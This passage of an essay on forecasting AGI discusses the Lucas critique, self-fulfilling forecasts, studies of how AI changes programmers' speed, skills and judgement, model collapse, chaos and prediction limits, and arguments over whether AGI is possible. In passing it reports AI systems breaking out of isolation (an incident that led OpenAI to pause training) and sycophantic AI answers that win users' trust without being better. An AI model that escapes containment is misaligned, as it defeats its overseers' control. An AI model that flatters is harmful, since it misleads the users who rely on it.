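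That looks like the one-sidedness Jedlička complains about, but GATE also omits feedbacks that would speed up growth. For example, it doesn't let AI accelerate research in other fields, which Epoch AI thinks may make GATE's economic forecasts too conservative. Including this effect would often produce hyperbolic growth, and the planner's calculation becomes hard to carry out when future consumption is unlimited. By contrast, GATE doesn't limit training data, which could make it predict automation too early. Nobody knows whether these omissions cancel out.

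### The Lucas critique

Even a model that includes the right feedbacks can fail when a policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists at the time used equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the equations described how people had behaved under the old policies. People's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do, so a change in policy changes their behaviour and shifts the fitted relations.

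His best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and companies expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears. In the 1970s, many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

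Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints, which should change less than their habits. GATE models investment this way, so if a user adds a tax on chips, it calculates a new investment plan instead of applying a spending rule fitted to the years without the tax. A trend line for training compute does not adjust in this way, because it describes what companies did when nobody limited them.

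OpenAI's proposed measure for its shared limits is vulnerable to the same problem. The company suggests combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, with other evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little by this measure. The large gains between them came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning. If perplexity became the main limit, companies would have a reason to work harder on those stages, and a given perplexity would then come with more capability than it does today. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture such gains, which is a good reason to combine it with other tests.

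### Forecasts that change their own chances

A reflexive forecast changes the behaviour of the people it is about, and so changes its own chance of coming true. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's classic 1948 example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Suppose a bank can pay out 30% of its deposits at once. If everyone expects few withdrawals, few people withdraw and the bank survives. If everyone expects withdrawals to exceed 30%, they all rush to withdraw first and the bank collapses. Either forecast comes true if people believe it, so studying the bank's accounts can't show which one will.

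Fisher and Severini see a similar process in AI. Companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable want to build it first, and their effort makes it more likely. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, that will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose AGI would arrive in 8 years if nobody reacted, but a public forecast of F years leads governments to add a delay of (20 − F)/4 years. A public forecast of 8 years causes a delay of 3 years, so AGI takes 11. If the forecast is 11 years instead, governments worry less and AGI arrives in 10.25 years. A forecast of 10.4 years causes a delay of 2.4 years and is exactly right. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast of this kind exists under fairly general conditions, if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.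 Finding that forecast requires knowing how people will react, which is usually the hardest part.

Moore's law is an example of a reflexive forecast, one that can influence the trend it predicts. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published joint roadmaps that set out which improvements each part of the manufacturing process would need, and by when. A company that made lenses or chemicals could prepare for a chip generation that didn't exist yet, because it expected everyone else to be ready on the same date.

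Companies had come to treat the forecast as a timetable, which helps explain why they kept increasing their research effort as progress became harder. Such a smooth curve is weak evidence that technology advances by a law of its own, because people kept adjusting their effort to maintain it. Even so, companies couldn't overcome every physical and financial obstacle, and doublings had slowed by the time the industry published its last roadmap of this kind in 2016.

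An AI company could use METR's trend as a target for its next model. Altman and Brockman's proposal would instead use a progress curve as a warning of when to stop and prove that safeguards are adequate. In both cases, publishing the curve could change the progress that follows.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many forecasters avoid these difficulties by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Jedlička quotes a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a singularity, "under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He considers this assumption very unrealistic. That is a good objection to using the result as a forecast, but the result can still be correct about what would happen if the assumption held.

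To get an unconditional forecast, one has to include how likely the condition is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance without a deliberate slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a probability of 40%. The overall chance is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15% = 36%

Quoting the 50% as the chance of AGI by 2030 leaves out the forecaster's doubts about politics. Critics make a similar mistake if they count the forecast as a failure when a slowdown happens and AGI doesn't arrive by 2030. The forecast was conditional on no slowdown, so the outcome is little evidence of whether the 50% was reasonable.

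Forecasters who assume no slowdown have to define a slowdown in advance, or they can blame any miss on one. By the end of 2026, someone whose forecast was running late could have pointed to OpenAI's 11-day pause, the scrapped release of GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's six-week delay. The length of a pause roughly limits how much lateness it can explain. If a forecast is two years late, a six-week delay explains only a small part of that, unless it also led to further restrictions or a loss of investment.

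A forecaster who assumes no deliberate slowdown but includes a rapid rise in investment counts one reaction to AI and leaves out another. Much of that investment is deliberate too, and some of it depends on investors believing forecasts of AGI. A fairer baseline would either hold both policy and investment on their present course or let both respond to what AI can do.

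## How people and AI systems change each other

People who work with an AI system can change within minutes, while governments and investors can take months to respond to AI. Human–AI coevolution is when people and AI systems keep influencing each other. For example, a video site's recommendation system learns from what people watch and affects what they watch next, which becomes data for its next update.

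Most forecasts of AGI treat human abilities and standards as fixed. METR's time horizon expresses AI capability in hours of human work and treats an hour of work as a constant unit. In models of AI research, people supply the ideas and judgment that AI can't yet provide. People also decide whether a piece of code or a research paper counts as a success. But working with AI can change how fast people work, what they learn and what they accept as a success.

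### How fast people work with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the programmers usually used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

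Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. A task that takes two hours without AI would have taken them about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 1 hour 36 minutes.

The programmers already knew the projects well, and the projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, with strict standards, so AI could help less than it might elsewhere. Becker and colleagues don't claim that the slowdown applies to other work or later models. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed may matter for longer than the slowdown, because many estimates of AI's effect on research, including the polls of Anthropic's staff, rely on similar impressions.

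METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to save time. The ten programmers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new programmers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates from the same data that AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected it to shorten substantially.

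METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because AI had changed who took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put some off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

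Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the programmer leaves the last two tasks out of the experiment, the experiment will show no saving. As AI becomes more useful, an experiment like this can miss more of its effect.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. Technical workers in METR's survey reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, whereas the median respondent reported working three times as fast. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needs one. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling labour makes research 83% faster, while multiplying it by 1.4 to 2 makes research only 20% to 46% faster. Even the lower figures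 may be too high, since they are based on self-reports. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Whether people lose skill or gain it

If AI does the work through which people learn, future researchers may be less able to supply what AI lacks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested a short-term version of this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants practised with an AI assistant and others without one. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems, which they could skip.

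| Test | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the loss. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants in the AI group who had copied the AI's answers. In the second experiment they used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipped problems was not statistically significant in that experiment.

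The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Both groups of AI users had similar pretest scores, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could have contributed.

Adults are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. It is more likely that the AI users had practised less and were less willing to make an effort once the help disappeared, especially as there was no penalty for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

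In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a new skill. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, then take a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, those who had used AI for the tasks averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, and the gap was largest in finding errors. They didn't finish the tasks significantly faster either. But average scores ranged from 24% to 86% depending on how people used AI, and those who asked it for explanations tended to do well.

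Other experiments have found gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. It also describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand school students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor improved the students' practice results by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints improved practice results by 127% and caused no detectable loss in the exam. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found no evidence that AI impaired later performance, possibly because its assistant made complete answers harder to request.

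Studies over longer periods are less conclusive because they don't assign AI at random. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of relying heavily on AI tended to improve more slowly, except for those on the rosters for two elite contests. AI may have slowed learning, or people who were already learning slowly may have relied on it more.

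Two studies of doctors looking for growths in the bowel also had different results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors, whose detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced it. The study compared the three months before with the three months after, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after AI use. The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI, but after it was removed, neither they nor the more experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting point. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a moderate loss or gain.

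Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across society. Records of AI use cover millions of conversations but don't show what the users can do alone. Most experiments that test this have at most about a thousand participants. Any loss of skill will probably have only a modest effect on AI research in the next few years. Even if every researcher became 17% less effective, research would be only 10% slower by Greenblatt's formula, and most of today's researchers learned their skills before they had capable AI. A forecast for 2050 depends much more on people who are now at school.

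### What people accept as right

AI can also change the standards by which people judge its work. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and say whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

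The network amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When a network can't find a reliable pattern, it can reduce its errors by choosing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then chose "more sad" every time. When they trained it on nearly accurate answers with the same slight bias, it didn't amplify the bias.

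New participants then judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed 33% of their answers when the network disagreed, whereas another group changed only 11% when a person disagreed. The network also affected the judgments people made before seeing its answer, with the share of "more sad" choices rising from half at the start to 61% by the last round. People paired with other people did not shift in this way. Among those who worked with the network but thought it was a person, the share reached 55%, so the belief that they were working with an AI explains part of the effect.

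An accurate AI had the opposite effect. In a task about the direction of moving dots, people who worked with one reduced their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased AI influenced people just as strongly as the accurate one, but people believed it had influenced them less.

Glickman and Sharot ran only one round of the feedback loop. They didn't train a new network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that bias would keep growing. People also became less biased with practice when they worked alone, which would counteract any such growth. People who glance at a dozen faces have little chance to discover a mistake, whereas a programmer who accepts bad code may find out when it crashes.

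Users' preferences could sustain a loop even without such errors of perception. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering AI answers made users trust the AI more, prefer it, and become less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. If a company trains its next model on such preferences, user approval can rise without the answers improving.

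### Models trained on the output of models

AI systems learn from human writing, but AI now produces much of the new text online. It can also influence what people write themselves, as chatbot phrases are entering everyday conversation, according to Communications of the ACM.

Language models can get worse when they are trained on text written by earlier models, a problem that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write a replacement training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

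When each AI model learns from text written by the one before, rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from 1,000 of the previous model's sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it from them.

Developers don't usually throw away the human text, though. When Shumailov's group kept 10% of the original data in each generation, the models deteriorated much less. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation's text is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so by the tenth generation it is ten times as large. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.65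 times its original size. Their experiments with language and image models gave similar results.

Synthetic text can be of no use in training even when the damage it does is limited. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that, in another simplified model, larger training sets could stop improving performance when as little as 1% of the data was synthetic. To improve by training on its own output, a model needs outside information, such as results from a program that checks its answers.

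A model that solves a mathematics problem in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of finding at least one correct solution in ten independent attempts. If a computer discards the wrong solutions, the next model can learn from work better than the first model's usual output. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by AI and filtered for quality, and they became much better at mathematics.

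Model collapse has not stopped AI progress. Reasoning models, which companies train partly on the models' own successful attempts, have improved faster than others. Collapse remains a greater danger on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. For these, developers have to rely on another AI system or on human judges, whose standards AI may also have changed.

### Intelligence in people, tools and institutions

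In all these loops, ability depends on both people and AI. Some systems theorists go further and argue that intelligence never belonged to individual minds. Heylighen made this case in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, who had discussed keeping an early AI inside a simulated world for safety. Heylighen argued that intelligence develops through rich, constant interaction with the outside world, so an isolated machine could not make itself superhuman. He expected superhuman intelligence only from the "global brain", a network of people and technology.

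*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes society as a network of interacting agents, including people, machines and organizations. It proposes an "intelligence expansion" in place of Good's intelligence explosion. This expansion began when people first made tools, and it can be sudden or gradual. Knowledge lets people change their surroundings, and the new surroundings create problems that take more knowledge to solve. For example, farming allowed people to settle, and larger settlements needed storage, building methods and ways to divide labour.

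This loop resembles the ones in models of AI research, but Veitas and Weinbaum draw a different conclusion from it. They think the world now changes faster than people can understand it, so decisions based on outdated models make society less stable. They hope for a "World of Views", in which many outlooks coexist and people form loose coalitions instead of relying on fixed hierarchies such as nation states. That hope depends on technology ending scarcity, which they expect but don't demonstrate.

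They also claim that interactions shape society much more than the characteristics of individual agents do. This underrates how much a single characteristic, such as how easily an agent can be copied, can change the interactions. A company can copy an AI researcher in minutes, but raising and educating a human one takes decades. A network that gains a million AI researchers in a year will behave differently from one that can't grow that fast.

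The premise that an AI is an isolated machine has also weakened since Heylighen wrote. AI agents now run programs, search the web and edit shared code. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote about 4% of all changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Some AI systems have broken out of isolation, as in the incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026.

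These agents owe much of their ability to tools, networks and code that people wrote, which Heylighen could cite in support of his argument. But this doesn't mean that people must remain an essential part of the network. In AI research, much of what an agent has to interact with is computers, which can run an experiment and return the result without a person. His argument holds up better in fields such as biology, where someone still has to grow the cells and wait for the results.

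### Changing numbers and changing measures

A model of AI progress can include some of these effects as numbers that vary over time. The time AI saves programmers is the clearest case, because the measured effect went from a 19% loss to a probable gain within about a year. A model that fixed it at the 2025 value would probably have got even the direction wrong. The effectiveness of new researchers and the share of checked AI output in training data could vary in the model in the same way, once someone measures how they change.

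Other effects change what a measurement means. For example, to time a person on a week-long task, METR needs someone to work for days without AI, which fewer people may be willing to do. If METR let them use AI and a 40-hour task then took 20 hours, a model that could only just complete the task would have a time horizon of 20 hours instead of 40, even though it was no less capable.

If people became slower at unaided work, newly timed tasks would make AI time horizons look longer. This error would be small compared with the trend. If people took 20% longer, the measured horizon would grow by about a quarter of a doubling, or one month of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Even if they took twice as long, it would grow by only one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress. Lost skill therefore can't explain much of the growth in time horizons, though it could matter more for a measure that rises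 slowly.

The definition of AGI has a similar problem if it requires a system to match skilled people, because they could be working alone or with AI. The standard for people working alone falls as they rely on AI and lose practice. If they can use the same AI, the standard rises with every new model, and the system matches them only when they no longer add anything to its work. A system could meet these two standards years apart. A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by naming a fixed comparison, such as the recorded performance of unaided professionals in 2022.

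Recorded performance doesn't help when success is a matter of opinion, because today's judges may have different standards from those of 2022. Researchers could give judges a mixture of old and new work without revealing its date or whether AI produced it. If the judges rate the old work differently than the original judges did, standards have changed, and researchers can use the difference to roughly correct the scores of newer AI systems.

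## What complexity implies about prediction

A model of AI progress can treat programmers' speed, people's skills and judges' standards as quantities that change. Some critics think this is not enough. They argue that technology and society form a complex system, and that nobody can predict such a system far ahead. A few add that the mind is too complex for anyone to build. But complexity researchers have also derived dates for a singularity, so complexity alone doesn't show that a forecast will fail. The critics offer several arguments linking the two, and some prove much more than others.

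### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, two starting points that nobody could tell apart lead to completely different results. A forecaster never knows the starting point exactly, and while the error is small it grows as

error = initial error · e^(k·t)

where t is time and k is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for that time gives the prediction horizon:

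T = (1/k) · ln(tolerance / initial error)

Better measurement extends the forecast horizon surprisingly little, because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error. If errors grow exponentially at rate k, they double every (ln 2)/k. Measuring the initial state 1,000 times as accurately adds (ln 1,000)/k to the horizon, which is just under ten doubling times. If errors double every day, this adds about ten days.

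Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. The table shows how many bounces it takes, at this rate, for the error to become as large as a disk 2.5 centimetres across.

| Initial error | Bounces until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
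| 1 nanometre | 10.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the size of an atom | 12 |

Each thousandfold improvement buys 4.3 more bounces.

Applied to AI, the argument is that progress is chaotic and nobody can measure its present state exactly, so forecasts fail beyond a horizon that better data can hardly extend. The claim about measurement is obviously true, so the argument depends on whether AI progress is chaotic.

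### Whether AI progress is chaotic

Rapid growth is not evidence of chaos, although the two are easily confused. If two quantities start 5% apart and grow exponentially at the same rate, they stay 5% apart. Forecasts of AI diverge mainly because forecasters disagree about the growth rate, as with METR's three doubling times, and better data helps a lot with this kind of error. A forecaster whose estimate of the growth rate is 10% too high will be wrong by a factor of two after ten doublings. If the estimate is only 1% too high, the forecast takes a hundred doublings to be that wrong. A tenfold better estimate thus makes the forecast horizon ten times as long, whereas in a chaotic system it would add only the time the error takes to double 3.3 times. This calculation assumes that the true growth rate stays constant, which critics deny, but a changing rate isn't evidence of chaos either.

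To demonstrate chaos, researchers need either equations they trust or a long, accurate record, and they have neither for AI progress. METR's series covers only a few years of capable models, with wide margins of error. A model whose variables change smoothly needs at least three variables to be chaotic, and the growth laws for population and algorithms have one or two. The world could still be chaotic even though these equations are not. Hamacher's market model became chaotic with some settings, and rivalry between AI companies might also produce chaos.

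Even if parts of the system are chaotic, the whole may be predictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic dynamics in people at every scale, from molecules to societies. Forecasters can't predict the weather in Norway more than about two weeks ahead, but they can predict that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a single resignation or failed training run might decide which company has the best model next spring without much affecting how far the industry gets in five years. In Epoch AI's test, several curves predicted capabilities six months ahead reasonably well. This is some evidence against a very short limit on how far ahead capabilities can be predicted, but little evidence about whether they can be predicted ten years ahead.

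Most writing about chaos and AI concerns a different question, how much a superintelligence could foresee. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that the laws of physics would limit its predictions too. In the section *The Power of Intelligence*, they accept that some patterns survive in chaos, such as the energy spectra of fluids, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, but they argue that it couldn't recover the information that chaos makes unpredictable.

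It is less clear how much this limits what a superintelligence could do. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that Heninger had shown a limit on prediction and then assumed a limit on skill. A pinball player doesn't need to predict twelve bounces, because they can watch the ball and adjust to each new position. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly accepts the limits on prediction but argues that they wouldn't stop an AI from outsmarting people.

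### Discoveries nobody can describe in advance

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against long-range forecasts without relying on chaos. His premises were that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that no scientific method can predict this growth because we can't know today what we will only learn tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

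The second premise is convincing when applied to the content of a discovery. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017. Anyone who had predicted it in 2010 in enough detail to build one would have invented it. Popper still thought some social prediction was possible, including conditional forecasts such as an economist's prediction of what a tax will do.

His argument therefore weakens a forecast of AGI to the extent that AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet. Nobody knows whether larger versions of known methods are enough, but if they are, the forecaster doesn't need any knowledge from the future.

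Forecasters can reply that the rate of discovery may be regular even if the content is unpredictable. A patent office can't describe next year's inventions but can estimate how many applications to expect. Gordon Moore could extend his curve in 1975 without knowing how engineers would make the chips of 1995.

Progress is easier to predict when it comes from many small discoveries than from a few large ones. If it consists of about 100 similar, independent discoveries a year on average, the yearly number will usually be between 80 and 120, and progress will look smooth. If it instead depends on breakthroughs that come once a decade on average, there is a 37% chance of none in the next decade and a 26% chance of two or more. Algorithmic progress seems to include both kinds. Many small improvements reduce the compute needed for training every year, but reasoning models brought a sudden jump.

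### Possibilities nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman makes a stronger claim than Popper. He calls everything one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". In chemistry, it consists of the molecules that a single reaction could make from existing ones. Each step changes what is possible next. For example, once some fish had air-filled sacs that helped them float, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live in those sacs.

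Kauffman argues that nobody could have listed such possibilities beforehand, just as nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver. A forecaster needs a list of possible outcomes to assign them probabilities. Kauffman concludes that without such a list, we can neither write equations for what will happen nor say how likely it is. On this view, biology and the economy differ from a dice game, in which we don't know the next throw but do know the six faces.

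This is a serious problem for anyone describing society in 2099, but a much smaller one for a forecaster asking whether some AI system will pass a particular test by 2030, because that question has two possible answers whatever else people invent. The forecaster may still overlook a possibility, such as a new way to train models or a new reason to ban them. That would make the probability less reliable, and perhaps badly wrong, but still meaningful.

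Kauffman and his colleagues have modelled how many new things appear, without predicting what they will be. In their model, people make new goods by combining existing ones. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty tools form 190, so doubling the tools roughly quadruples the combinations. If a fixed share of the combinations is useful, the number of goods rises slowly for a long time and then explodes. A theory that treats novelty as unforeseeable can therefore still include a hyperbola like von Foerster's, subject to the same doubts about whether the share stays fixed.

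### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a complexity argument against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their premises as the claims that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of this by 2045.

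They based their pessimism about the brain on what they called the complexity brake, the idea that understanding slows instead of accelerating as scientists go deeper into a natural system, because they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. In a comparison reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also have to know how the parts work together. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as writing that to keep to Kurzweil's dates, "we absolutely require a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the brain. AI Impacts judged that they gave too little support for this to evaluate it.

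In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen that the brain's design can't be as complicated as the finished brain, because the genome that specifies it is small. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, half of it for the brain. Recording the connections in an adult brain would take far more than that, so many of them must follow repeated patterns or come from learning. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to catalogue every connection, but it doesn't show that people can find the design quickly, since a short program can be extremely hard to work out from its results.

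Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law. Kurzweil answered that nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the pressure of the gas is highly predictable. The comparison works if AI progress is the sum of many small independent contributions, but less well for a field in which a handful of companies watch each other and change course together.

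In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) questioned whether anyone has to understand the brain, arguing that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand.

Fifteen years later, Allen and Greaves look right about neuroscience. Researchers published a full wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with roughly 140,000 neurons, only in 2024. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. But AI advanced anyway, because researchers built systems from scratch, an approach that Allen and Greaves had considered hopelessly slow. They had noted that AI programs were narrow and brittle, so that an excellent chess program couldn't use its skill in other games. By 2026 one general model could write software, prove theorems and complete some assignments that take a person a work week.

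Kurzweil was closer on the pace of AI, though he too expected much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Cannon was right that AI could do without understanding, but he mistakenly thought scanning would make this possible. All of them argued mainly about brains, while the decisive method came from elsewhere, as Popper would have expected. The forecast concerns 2045, so it remains open.

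The complexity brake, in its more general form, is the exponent b from the models of AI research. Growing research effort can offset it, and AI companies have increased their effort enormously since 2011.

### Whether minds are too complex to build

The strongest claim comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. A reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* went looking for the best technical book-length case against imminent, world-ending AI and chose theirs. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows:

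1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate in software the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system as the source of thought.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
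6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

If AGI is impossible, a singularity is impossible too. A singularity would require a machine that can design a more intelligent machine, and in the early stages the machine would have to persuade people to help with a series of complicated goals. Landgrebe and Smith think only an AGI could do that.

They distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what is impossible under the laws of physics, and what is impossible for mathematical reasons. They mainly mean the third, and by "impossible" they mean "not ever". They say that no machine will match even the general cognitive performance of a crow, whatever kind of AI software anyone might invent. Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater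 than the invention of the calculus.

Landgrebe and Smith's case for the fourth premise relies partly on two properties of complex systems. Averages over time and space lose information about such systems, and what happens next can depend on much more than the last step or two. Conversations have both properties, since a remark may refer to something from an hour ago or from childhood, and no collection of past conversations is representative of future ones. Landgrebe and Smith infer that a model fitted to past conversations will fail in new ones.

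### Rapaport's reply

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) replies to nearly every step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, objects mainly to their use of "cannot", which may mean either that we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method can exist. They need the second claim but, in his view, support only the first.

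Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, by showing that assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about complex systems, but rely on a review of existing methods and on the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. He adds that prehistoric hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. The textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith recommend also contradicts them. Its introduction rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describes them as algorithmic.

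Rapaport also doubts that an AGI needs a perfect model of anything. Human drivers manage with a very incomplete picture of the road. A balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas would fly worse, because nearly all of that information is a distraction. An AGI would need only to perform within the range of human ability, and people vary and make mistakes.

Rapaport's third objection is to the second premise, that engineers must emulate the brain. AI researchers usually want a system that achieves results similar to the brain's, whatever goes on inside it. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who proves that no ladder can reach the moon and forgets about rockets.

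Landgrebe and Smith might answer that approximate models fail too, because their errors grow exponentially in a complex system. This is the same problem as in pinball, and it has the same solution. A speaker doesn't have to predict a whole conversation, because each reply brings new information that the speaker can use to correct a misunderstanding before it grows.

### Training without a model of the mind

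Rapaport could point mostly to routes that might exist. He doubted that the language models of the time were such a route, because he thought they lacked real understanding, and hoped for combinations with other methods. Since then, trained systems have become a much stronger counterexample to the second premise.

To train a language model, developers start with a network of adjustable numbers set at random. The network predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure changes each number slightly to reduce the error. The developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text, then reward successful attempts at tasks. No one writes down a predictive model of a brain during this process, and evolution didn't have one either.

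Landgrebe and Smith thought trained networks would fail as well. In their view, a trained network is still a mathematical model of a complex system's output. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data a network would need to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. They expected machines to miss puns and answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

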